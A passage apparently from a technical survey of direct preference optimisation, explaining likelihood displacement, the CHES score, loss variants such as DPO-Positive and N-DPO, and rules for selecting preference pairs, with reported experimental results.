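The reason lies in how a model chooses its next token. It computes a vector for the context, and it also has a fixed-length vector $w_z$ for every token $z$ in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of the two vectors, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. A DPO step moves the context vector along $w_+ - w_-$, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Each token's score therefore changes in proportion to

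$$\langle w_z,\; w_+ - w_- \rangle$$

For the preferred token this equals $\|w_+\|^2 - \langle w_+, w_-\rangle$. The more the two tokens have in common, the more the second term subtracts, and the less the difference $w_+ - w_-$ points towards the preferred token. Some third token may match the difference better than the preferred token does.

An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how "Yes" can win. The first number in each vector stands for how affirmative the word is.

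| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 30% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 | 10% | 70% |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it means moving towards agreement. "No" is now about 126 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, so DPO's loss has fallen. In the real models, Razin and colleagues often found that a large part of the difference was perpendicular to the preferred token's vector.

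Training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the context vector stays fixed, this probability never falls. Displacement therefore depends on changes in how the model represents the context. This counts against an earlier hypothesis by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, who suggested that lowering the rejected token's probability shifts probability to tokens that are already likely. They had analysed a model with fixed context vectors, where displacement cannot occur.

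### The CHES score

A longer response has a context vector at every position, computed from the prompt and the tokens so far. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

The first term measures how much the model's internal vectors for the two responses overlap. With more overlap, training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the preferred one more. The second term measures how well the preferred response's vectors align with one another. When they align, updates that favor its tokens reinforce each other. A higher score predicts more displacement. In the full theory, each product of two vectors has a coefficient that depends on the model's prediction errors. Razin and colleagues found that these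 coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to 1.

The score can also be written as $-\langle H^+, H^+ - H^- \rangle$, which has the same form as the one-token case. It is high when the difference between the responses doesn't point towards the preferred one. Two identical responses score 0, and a pair scores above 0 if $H^-$ extends further than $H^+$ in the direction of $H^+$, so the score is not an ordinary measure of similarity. A pair can easily score above 0 when the rejected response is longer. In Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the inner products between the vectors of paired UltraFeedback responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. A length-normalised version avoids this by using averages instead of sums.

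To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained separate copies of three models on each subset with DPO. Ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses lost a lot of probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones.

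They repeated the test with pairs ranked either by length-adjusted edit distance or by the similarity of the two responses' final vectors. Neither ranking predicted displacement. In nearly all of these subsets, including those with the most similar wording, the preferred responses became more probable. Similarity in wording is therefore distinct from similarity inside the model, since two refusals can use different words and still have nearly the same representation. But different models wrote UltraFeedback's responses independently, so few of its pairs are likely to resemble an answer and a light revision of it.

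### Pairs that differ by one token

Earlier work offers an explanation for such revisions. In *Smaug* (2024), Arka Pal and colleagues observed that DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses when the paired responses were only a few edits apart. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worked out what happens at each position when the two responses differ by one token in the middle.

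In the pair that names Canberra or Sydney, the words before the city don't change in probability, and at the city itself "Canberra" gains and "Sydney" loses. The preferred response can lose probability on the shared words after the city, about the federation. Yuan and colleagues adopt Pal and colleagues' assumption that the model predicts these words more confidently after the right city than after the wrong one. Suppose the model gives the next word a probability of 90% after "Canberra" and 70% after "Sydney". The push on a word's score is proportional to the gap between its probability and 100%, so the upward push from the Canberra response is 0.1 and the downward push from the Sydney response is 0.3. If the contexts are so alike that each push applies fully in both, the word becomes less probable after "Canberra" too.

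By the formula of Yuan and colleagues, a step of size 1 then lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 0.04 for each such word. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" started out equally likely, the city name raises it by 1, so the preferred response becomes less likely overall if more than 25 such words follow.

They confirmed the pattern with GPT-2 small, trained to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were only "Positive" or "Negative", the correct one gained probability. When the same words followed the label in both responses, the correct response lost probability, and it lost more when the shared ending was longer. The pairs that Microsoft built for Phi-4 by pivotal token search end at the token that differs, so this mechanism cannot affect them. Training on them could still cause displacement, since it also occurred with the one-token responses "No" and "Never".

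Yuan and colleagues also give a general condition. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. After a small DPO step, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The probability of the preferred response falls if the directions $g_w$ and $g_l$ are closely aligned and $g_l$ is longer, which Yuan and colleagues often found. If $g_w$ is longer, the probabilities of both responses may rise.

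Pal and colleagues' remedy, *DPO-Positive*, penalises any fall in the preferred response. With $\rho(y)$ again standing for a response's probability relative to the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) - \lambda \max(0,\, -\log\rho(y_w))\big)$$

The last term is zero while the preferred response is at least as probable as it was at the start, so the loss equals DPO's. Once the preferred response becomes less probable than that, the push towards it has weight $\beta + \lambda$, while the push against the rejected response still has weight $\beta$. The preferred response's probability can then fall only if $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ exceeds $(1+\lambda/\beta)\|g_w\|^2$. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts, the preferred summaries became less probable under DPO and more probable under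 DPO-Positive.

### A model that refused less after training to refuse

In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, and a judge model marked whether each response was a refusal. If only one was, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

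DPO had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on test prompts. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Razin and colleagues compare these pairs to "No" and "Never", because lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other and made harmful answers more likely.

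But these pairs also had almost no quality gap. For a prompt that calls for a refusal, two refusals are about equally good, and choosing the preferred one at random gave similar results. The labels in most of the data carried hardly any information about safety, and every rejected refusal pushed the model away from refusing. The experiment shows the danger of pairs that are alike in both representation and quality, but it doesn't test pairs that are nearly identical except for one serious error.

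The same applies to the remedy that worked best. Razin and colleagues raised the refusal rate by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have the lowest scores, so the filter selected for a large quality gap as well as for dissimilarity. Keeping only these mixed pairs might also have worked.

Training only on pairs in which both answers were harmful also lowered the refusal rate. Displacement alone does not easily explain this, because the probability lost by the preferred harmful answers could have gone to refusals.

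### Causes other than similarity

Later work suggests that similar responses are only part of the explanation. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace one cause to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. They prove that a penalty covering only the responses in the dataset, instead of every possible response, leads to the same loss. Under that weaker penalty, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best model gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability. This limit comes from the function $t \log t$ in the KL formula, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, so it doesn't depend on how similar the responses are.

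The replacement, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, where the probability hasn't changed. This divides $\beta$ by each response's probability ratio, so $\beta$ doubles for a response whose probability has halved. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall to the cancellation of $Z(x)$, because without that term the loss doesn't control the pair's total probability. They also found that a few tokens account for much of the fall. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10, making the token about 22,000 times less probable. One such token makes the whole response less probable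 by the same factor, even if the model would now write almost the same answer with one word changed. This helps explain why models often improve under DPO while the preferred responses become less probable.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that displacement may also come from interference between pairs. A single step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of others with similar meaning. With many pairs, steps on one pair also changed the probabilities of related responses in the others.

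### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred response to DPO's loss. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs by CHES raised the refusal rate more. However, filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering would help in general instruction-following.

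Im and colleagues compared several losses on UltraFeedback. Their own, N-DPO, doesn't force the preferred response up. It adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, moves away from its starting value. The table shows each model's AlpacaEval 2 score, with a correction for length, and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B: other tests | Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B: other tests |
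|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | – | 18.2 | – |
| DPO | 21.7 | −3.3 | 23.7 | −2.8 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 4.1 | +0.5 | 20.1 | +3.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9 | +1.4 | 18.2 | +0.8 |
| N-DPO | 25.0 | +3.0 | 25.5 | −1.0 |

Both losses that raise the probability of the preferred response protected general abilities but gave worse chat answers than DPO. Llama's score probably collapsed with the fine-tuning term partly because most of UltraFeedback's preferred responses came from weaker models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score of OLMo-7B-SFT, a much weaker model, also fell, from 4.5 to 2.7.

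Preventing displacement doesn't guarantee a better model either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that a fine-tuning term largely stopped preferred responses from losing probability. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants reliably beat the original after correction for the number of comparisons.

Anchoring protects reliably only when responses are short. In the invented example, if "No" can't fall below its initial 85%, "Yes" can't rise above 15%. But any particular 50-word refusal has a tiny probability, and there are many other ways to refuse. APO-zero or DPO-Positive could therefore keep that refusal as probable as before while refusals in general became rarer. This may be why, in the refusal experiment, changing the data worked better than changing the loss.

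*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that filtering throws away useful comparisons. Its method, ComPO, trains with an ordinary loss on clear pairs and separately handles pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under the reference model. For these, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and combines the results into an update. The check is a form of anchoring, since a change that lowers both probabilities doesn't pass. The paper reports better results than existing methods on several families of models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and evidence of less displacement.

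### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A reward model scores responses rather than writing them, so training it on near-identical pairs, as Crome did with edited answers, can't lower the probability of the preferred response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared reward models that have a separate scoring layer with the implicit rewards that DPO uses, keeping the data, loss and underlying model the same. The implicit rewards relied more on superficial cues from individual tokens and often generalised worse, which is another reason to prefer training a separate reward model.

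Later reinforcement learning can still make correct responses less probable. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers to each mathematics question and measured how one GRPO update changed the probability of the correct ones. Many gained very little, and with one 1.5-billion-parameter model a significant share lost probability. The affected questions had wrong answers that were almost right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. Penalising those answers also penalised the reasoning they shared with correct ones. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar effect for models that use search tools, and finds that it grows when the wrong responses are improbable as well as similar to the correct ones.

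Ignoring wrong answers altogether made correct answers more probable but lowered one model's average score by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the penalty on the wrong-answer tokens that most reduced the probability of correct answers, which improved results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise recommends judging wrong answers token by token.

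If "Yes" became common, the model would soon write it during reinforcement learning, and a sound reward model would give it a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset lacks this safeguard because the response would never appear in that dataset.

### Near-identical pairs with a different loss

The experiments with "No" and "Never" and with refusals used DPO and a similar unanchored loss, so they are evidence against training on similar pairs with such losses, especially when the pairs have no clear quality gap. They did not test whether near-identical pairs are useful with a better loss, but *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly.

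The models read a text and list its contents as structured records. Each record has a label, supporting words from the text and, in some tasks, links to other records. In each pair, the preferred output is the correct list, and the rejected one is a copy with a single error, such as a missing record, a wrong link or a label that the model often confuses with the right one. The preferred output is better, but the two share most of their brackets, field names and entries.

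TAB-PO adds a fine-tuning term to DPO's loss, but only for those tokens of the correct output to which the model currently gives a low probability. Fodeh and colleagues trained six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all of which had already been fine-tuned on the tasks. These are the average changes in F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100:

| Loss | Main labels in clinical communication | Relations in scientific texts |
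|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +7.9 |

DPO gained almost nothing from these pairs. Protecting the whole preferred response helped only slightly, while protecting its uncertain tokens made a large difference. Some of that gain may not depend on the pairs, however, because the added term is ordinary fine-tuning on the hardest parts of the correct output.

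A more drastic solution is to remove the shared text from the loss, but this did not work in *TD-DPO* (2026), which trained a model to avoid flattery in conversations about autism. When the loss ignored every token the two responses shared, the score on a sycophancy test fell from 92.3 to 87.9, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. The shared tokens seem to keep the rest of the response stable.

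Fodeh and colleagues could safely use a term that raises the probability of the preferred output because they knew that output was correct. The same term would do harm in the example of the 8s and the 9s, where the model already writes better answers than the preferred one.

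## Choosing pairs from a pool of responses

Most developers make pairs by sampling several answers to each prompt, scoring them with a reward model or an AI judge, and picking two, rather than by editing responses. Five answers give 10 possible pairs and 200 answers give 19,900, so the rule for picking matters a lot.

Suppose a model writes five answers, A to E, and a judge scores them 9, 8, 6, 5 and 1. A and C follow the same outline and differ in only 60 tokens. D and E differ in 350, and every other pair differs in 200 to 300. The rules in common use would pick different pairs:

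| Rule | Pair | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over E | The label is almost certainly right and the difference in quality is large. |
| Best against random | A over B, C, D or E | The preferred answer is as good as possible, and the rejected ones show a range of faults. |
| Moderate gap | A over C, B over C or B over D | The gap is wide enough to trust but not so wide that the comparison is trivial. |
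| Least similar pair | D over E | Annotators can easily tell the answers apart, so they make fewer mistakes. |
| Largest gap per unit of distance | A over C | Much of the difference between the answers concerns quality. |

### Best against worst

The usual practice is to sample several answers to each prompt, typically about five, and pair the highest-scored with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that taking more samples doesn't make this work better, even though the best of 200 answers is better than the best of five. They trained two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on the models' own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. As the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, AlpacaEval 2 scores fluctuated or fell for three of the models, and the fourth improved slightly before declining.

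To find out why, they treated the scores for each prompt as a normal distribution and picked seven of the 200 answers: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then trained on all 21 possible pairs. The table shows the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores when the preferred answer was always the highest-scored one. "Base" models had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and "Instruct" models were the developers' released chat versions.

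| Rejected answer | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected answer from two standard deviations below the mean score. This worked best for all four models, although for Llama Instruct anything from there up to the mean worked about equally well. The results for rejected answers at the mean are the closest thing to a test of pairing the best answer with a random one, since a random answer's expected score is the mean. By that measure, pairing the best answer with a random one works better than pairing it with the worst for three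 of the models, but clearly worse for Mistral Instruct.

The training losses suggest why both extremes do badly. Pairing the best answer with a rejected answer two standard deviations above the mean barely reduced the loss, so the model was failing to tell the two apart. Pairing it with the worst answer reduced the loss more than any other choice of rejected answer, but the resulting models were worse, which looks like overfitting.

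The simpler, practical version of the rule takes the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all the samples as the preferred one. For a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below. Pairing the best and worst of five samples is therefore fairly moderate, with a typical gap of 2.3 standard deviations, and becomes extreme only when the pool grows.

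With 400 samples, Llama Instruct scored 49.1 under this version and 42.0 when the best response was paired with the worst. But earlier work had reported 48.2 for best-worst pairs with only five samples. Sampling 80 times as many responses improved on that score by less than a point, so a small pool is enough for most developers.

### A moderate gap between good answers

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, directly tested the effect of the score gap between the two answers in a pair. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues also used. For each prompt, they took four answers from this model and four from a pool of other open models, and had Llama 3.1 70B score each answer from 0 to 9. They then built datasets of equal size with gaps of 1, 2 or 3, and 4 or more.

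Averaged over six benchmarks, moderate gaps beat small gaps by 1.3 points and large gaps by 5.4. On ArenaHard, they beat large gaps by 11.8 points but small gaps by only 0.2. Large gaps therefore hurt performance far more than small gaps did, even though small gaps are the ones that usually raise concerns about noisy labels.

He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The make-up of the pool may also matter. When answers come from many models, the widest gaps probably tend to be between a strong model's answer and a weak model's, which differ in style as well as quality.

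The level of the scores mattered even more than the gap. With the distribution of gaps held the same, training on pairs whose preferred answer scored 8 or 9 beat training on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points on average. A pair scored 9 and 7 is thus more useful for training than a pair scored 3 and 1, though the relative preference is identical. This supports Pan and colleagues' view that the preferred response matters most, and it fairly directly measures what a developer loses by keeping the preference and discarding the scores.

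Comparing ways of collecting scores supports the same conclusion. The trained model averaged 43.5 over five benchmarks when the judge scored each answer alone, compared with 41.5 when the judge saw both answers at once, and detailed guidelines made the results slightly worse.

In a last test, the team added its rules one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs. Choosing moderate gaps raised the average from 42.2 to 42.6, and requiring high scores raised it to 44.0. So choosing moderate gaps helped only a little when the starting data was ordinary rather than made up entirely of pairs with wide gaps.

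### Recipes from 2026

Recent recipes mostly still pair responses with a wide gap in score, but add a safeguard against irrelevant differences. In *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of open Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) sample four answers per prompt and pair the highest-scored with the lowest. They drop the pair if one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits the most familiar irrelevant difference, length, without requiring the answers to share any wording. However, the preferred answer could still be the longer one in most of the remaining pairs.

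*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which studies models that work with images, sets both absolute and relative standards for choosing pairs. The preferred answer must be basically correct, the rejected one must have a definite flaw, and the gap between them must exceed a minimum. The four qualifying pairs with the widest gaps go into the data, with no answer used more than twice.

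*DharmaOCR* (2026), on reading text from images, also sets a minimum gap between the two responses. If the better answer scores at least 900, it must lead by at least 200. According to the paper, a very small gap makes the updates for the two responses similar, so they interfere, as in the work on likelihood displacement. The method deliberately keeps answers that degenerated, but only as rejected responses.

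A softer rule in *Ada-RS* (2026) accepts a pair at random, with a probability that depends on how far its gap $\Delta$ falls short of the widest gap in the pool:

$$p = e^{(\Delta - \Delta_{\max})/\tau}$$

If the widest gap is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has a 37% chance of acceptance. A small $\tau$ makes the rule close to always pairing the best response with the worst, and a large $\tau$ makes the choice of pairs nearly random.

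Some developers don't rank responses when a program or a trusted label can check the answer. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to check actions in graphical interfaces from screenshots taken before and after. The model answers each question five times. The method then pairs up to two answers that have the wrong verdict with answers that have the right one, in the order they were written. This is close to pairing the best response with a random one. As the paper acknowledges, a right verdict doesn't guarantee a right explanation, so some preferred answers may contain bad reasoning.

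### The least similar pair

In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) expected similar answers to teach a more precise boundary between good and bad, but they also expected annotators to mislabel such answers more often. They measured similarity by comparing the answers' embeddings.

They sorted Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs by similarity and trained three models, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, on the more similar half, the less similar half or a random half. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those it gave before DPO. The win rates for Llama 2 7B were:

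| Training pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| More similar half | 66% | 78% |
| Random half | 67% | 76% |
| Less similar half | 72% | 80% |

Each figure rests on 100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.74 percentage points, but their standard errors imply about 7, so no single difference is strong evidence. The pattern across all three models is more informative. The less similar half did better than the random half in all six comparisons, while the more similar half did better in three and worse in three. Dissimilar pairs probably help a little, and there is no good evidence that similar pairs do worse than average.

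They attribute the result to label errors. When GPT-4 relabelled samples of the pairs, it agreed with the original labels more often for dissimilar pairs than for similar ones. If label errors are the whole cause, the result is little evidence about pairs whose labels are certain, such as an answer and a copy of it with one wrong date.

On a second dataset, with three Reddit replies per prompt, the least similar pair wasn't the best choice either. The best results came from grouping the replies into two clusters and taking the reply nearest the centre of each. With only three replies, this method picks the least similar pair for some prompts and a less extreme pair for others. After training on these pairs, Llama 2's average lead for the preferred reply on test pairs was 3.65, compared with 3.28 for the least similar pairs, 3.18 for random pairs and 2.85 for the most similar pairs.

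### The largest gap per unit of distance

The rules so far look at quality or at similarity. Huang and Goyal combine the two in their distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the gap between the two reward-model scores, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses. The numerator stands for the differences a developer wants and the denominator for all differences, so a high value means that much of the difference between the two responses is in quality.

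One pair might have a gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30. Its numerator is $\sigma(0.03) - 0.5 = 0.0075$, and dividing by 431 gives $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$. A second pair might have a gap of 0.02, an edit distance of 150 and a log-probability difference of 20, which gives $0.005/171 = 2.9 \times 10^{-5}$. The rule therefore picks the second pair, whereas pairing the best response with the worst would pick the first.

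Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer response, so the formula tends to give pairs of short answers high values even when they share no wording. The numerator also depends on the reward model's scale. Huang and Goyal used ArmoRM, whose scores for one prompt differ by hundredths, and at that scale doubling the gap doubles the numerator. With a reward model whose scores differ by several points, the numerator is 0.493 for a gap of 5 and 0.49995 for a gap of 10, so the rule would choose almost entirely by edit distance among pairs with any clear gap.

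To test the measure, they trained models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average with the improvement in AlpacaEval score:

| Property of the dataset | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| DCRM | 0.59 |
| Quality gap | 0.43 |
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Log-probability difference | −0.55 |

DCRM is the best predictor by a small margin. It accounts for about 35% of the variation (the squared correlation), and the log-probability difference alone accounts for 30%.

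In this comparison, the source of the responses also varied along with their distance. Pairs from the model in training had the highest DCRM and, for Llama 2, gave the best result, 22.4 against 14.1 for pairs from Gemma 2 and Mistral. On-policy data might have helped for reasons unrelated to distance. The Llama 3.2 1B results are some evidence against this, since that model did slightly better when trained on pairs from Gemma 2 (24.6), which were closer together, than on its own pairs (22.8).

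One comparison in the data keeps the texts fixed and changes only the labels. Each pair had one Gemma and one Mistral answer, and either the reward model chose the preferred answer or Gemma's answer was always preferred. The reward model chose Gemma's answer in about 70% of pairs. Llama 3.2 scored 20.0 when trained with the reward model's labels and 10.3 when Gemma's answer was always preferred, which is below its starting score of 14.2. So wrong or uninformative labels can turn a gain into a loss even when the distance between the responses is unchanged.

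### Re-pairing the same responses

A fairer test of distance keeps the pool of responses and changes only the pairing. Huang and Goyal did this by picking the pair with the highest DCRM from the five answers to each prompt that they had already sampled:

| Model and source of the answers | Edit distance | Gap (× 100) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, own answers | 427 → 370 | 2.82 → 2.52 | 22.4 → 22.4 |
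| Llama 2, Mistral's answers | 526 → 410 | 2.13 → 1.79 | 15.5 → 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2, own answers | 434 → 356 | 4.22 → 3.58 | 22.8 → 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2, Mistral's answers | 526 → 339 | 2.13 → 1.78 | 19.4 → 21.7 |

The original pairs matched the best response with the worst, so re-pairing could only narrow the gap. Three of the four models still improved by about two points, which is the best evidence from sampled data that shorter distances help. The exception was Llama 2, and Huang and Goyal suspect that its own answers were so alike that re-pairing changed little.

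The reported gains were larger, at 2.7 and 4.5 points, for pairs of one Gemma and one Mistral answer. The original data had one answer from each model, while the new pairs were chosen from five answers per model. The gap also widened, so these gains don't isolate the effect of distance.

The reason for the improvement is less certain. If re-pairing works by removing irrelevant differences, the share of differences that concern quality and favor the preferred response should rise. In GPT-4o mini's lists of differences, that share rose by at most 2.8 percentage points, and for Llama 2's own answers it fell slightly. With 600 differences per dataset, changes this small are close to what chance alone would produce.

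The two distances also aren't equally useful. Leaving edit distance out of the formula raised Llama 2's AlpacaEval score from 22.4 to 24.0 and lowered its ArenaHard score from 16.1 to 14.6. Leaving out the gap, and so choosing by similarity alone, gave much worse scores on both benchmarks. Even after re-pairing, the two responses differed by more than 300 tokens. Independent samples are rarely near-identical, so choosing among them, by any rule, can't test pairs like the one that names Canberra and Sydney.

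### Whose answers to reject

How useful a pair is for training also depends on which model wrote each response. In the *AIR* experiments, the best mix paired a response from the model being trained with one from another model, and either could be the preferred one. This mix averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. The average was 23.4 when the model's own response was always preferred, and 15.9 when it was always rejected, which was lower than before training.

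If one side of every pair comes from the same model, traits of that model's responses predict the label, as in the control data for CLAIR. Always rejecting answers from the model being trained also lowers the probability of everything it would normally write.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, asked where the rejected answers should come from when a stronger model writes the preferred ones. Their students were Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on programs by GPT-4o. Each pair had a correct GPT-4o program as the preferred answer and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one, and only the source of the failed program varied.

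In all 18 combinations tried, the student became a better programmer when trained on a smaller model's failures than on its own, even though its own are the mistakes it needs to stop making. With a 14-billion-parameter student, replacing its own failures with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%. Generating failures with the smaller models also took between 1% and 50% of the computing power needed to generate them with the student.

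Cai and colleagues suggest that the student's failures are near misses, which give DPO little to contrast with correct responses. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs clearly from a correct one. But a program that goes wrong only when every number is negative, by returning zero, is nearly right, and training the model to reject it also discourages the parts that are correct.

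This result isn't evidence against near-identical pairs, because GPT-4o and the student wrote their programs separately. Even when the student's program was a near miss, the two programs differed much more in variable names, comments and layout than in substance. A near-identical pair would have kept the student's program and corrected only the faulty line.

Other tests showed that some of the gain had little to do with particular mistakes. Failed programs moved to the wrong prompts still worked better than gibberish of the same length, by up to 1.3 points, and so did programs with their tokens shuffled, by up to 0.7. The model must have learned something general from DPO, perhaps to avoid code that looks like a weak model's.

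### Choosing pairs by their effect on training

A rule can also estimate what a training step on each pair would do. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive one for models that imitate a particular person's writing. Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the quality of the two answers and $\hat z$ the preferred answer's current lead in implicit reward. The expected improvement in quality from one DPO step is then roughly proportional to

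$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,(q_w - q_l)$$

The rule picks the pair with the highest value, so it favors wide gaps that the model hasn't yet learned. Before training, every lead is zero, so the rule pairs the best response with the worst.

The derivation assumes that the gradients of the two answers are equally long and nearly perpendicular, which is least plausible for similar answers. The paper's fuller expression multiplies the improvement by $1-c$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. At a cosine of 0.9, a step on the pair achieves a tenth of what it would if the gradients were perpendicular. By this estimate, training on near-identical pairs is slow but not harmful.

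In the experiments, Llama 2 7B wrote ten candidates per prompt, and quality was measured by word overlap (ROUGE) with the person's own text. On news headlines, the fine-tuned model scored 0.224 before DPO. Training it with DPO to prefer the person's own text to a random sample lowered the score to 0.164. Pairing the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards gave 0.196, pairing those with the widest gap in quality gave 0.251, and the full rule gave 0.264. On abstracts, the last two methods both scored 0.448. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing by quality, but the evaluation used the same measure as the selection, which favors both versions of the rule.

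Selection rules can also decide which pairs to send to a judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) considers one rule that picks the pair whose result is most uncertain, and another, double Thompson sampling, that tends to pick two answers that might each be the best. Double Thompson sampling would often pair two good answers with a small gap between them. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selection rules for DPO on freshly sampled answers, with labels and training steps held constant, and found that random selection was hard to beat.

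### Why the rules disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the scores. If a judge's score for an answer varies with a standard deviation of 1 around its true value, the judge will rank two answers in the wrong order about 24% of the time when their true scores differ by 1, about 8% when they differ by 2, and less than 2% when they differ by 3. A developer with a poor judge should therefore want wider gaps than one with a good judge. Ordinary noise doesn't explain why pairs with the widest gaps do badly, because those gaps remain the widest on average after correcting for noise. A more likely cause is unusual answers, such as broken text that the model would seldom write or flattery that the reward model scores too highly.

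A "wide" gap also means different things in different pools. Xiao and colleagues sampled only from the model being trained, so their wide gaps separated that model's better responses from its worse ones. In *AIR*, a wide gap could separate responses from two different models. A rule that works on one kind of pool may fail on the other, and a gap of four points on a judge's scale has no fixed equivalent in standard deviations.

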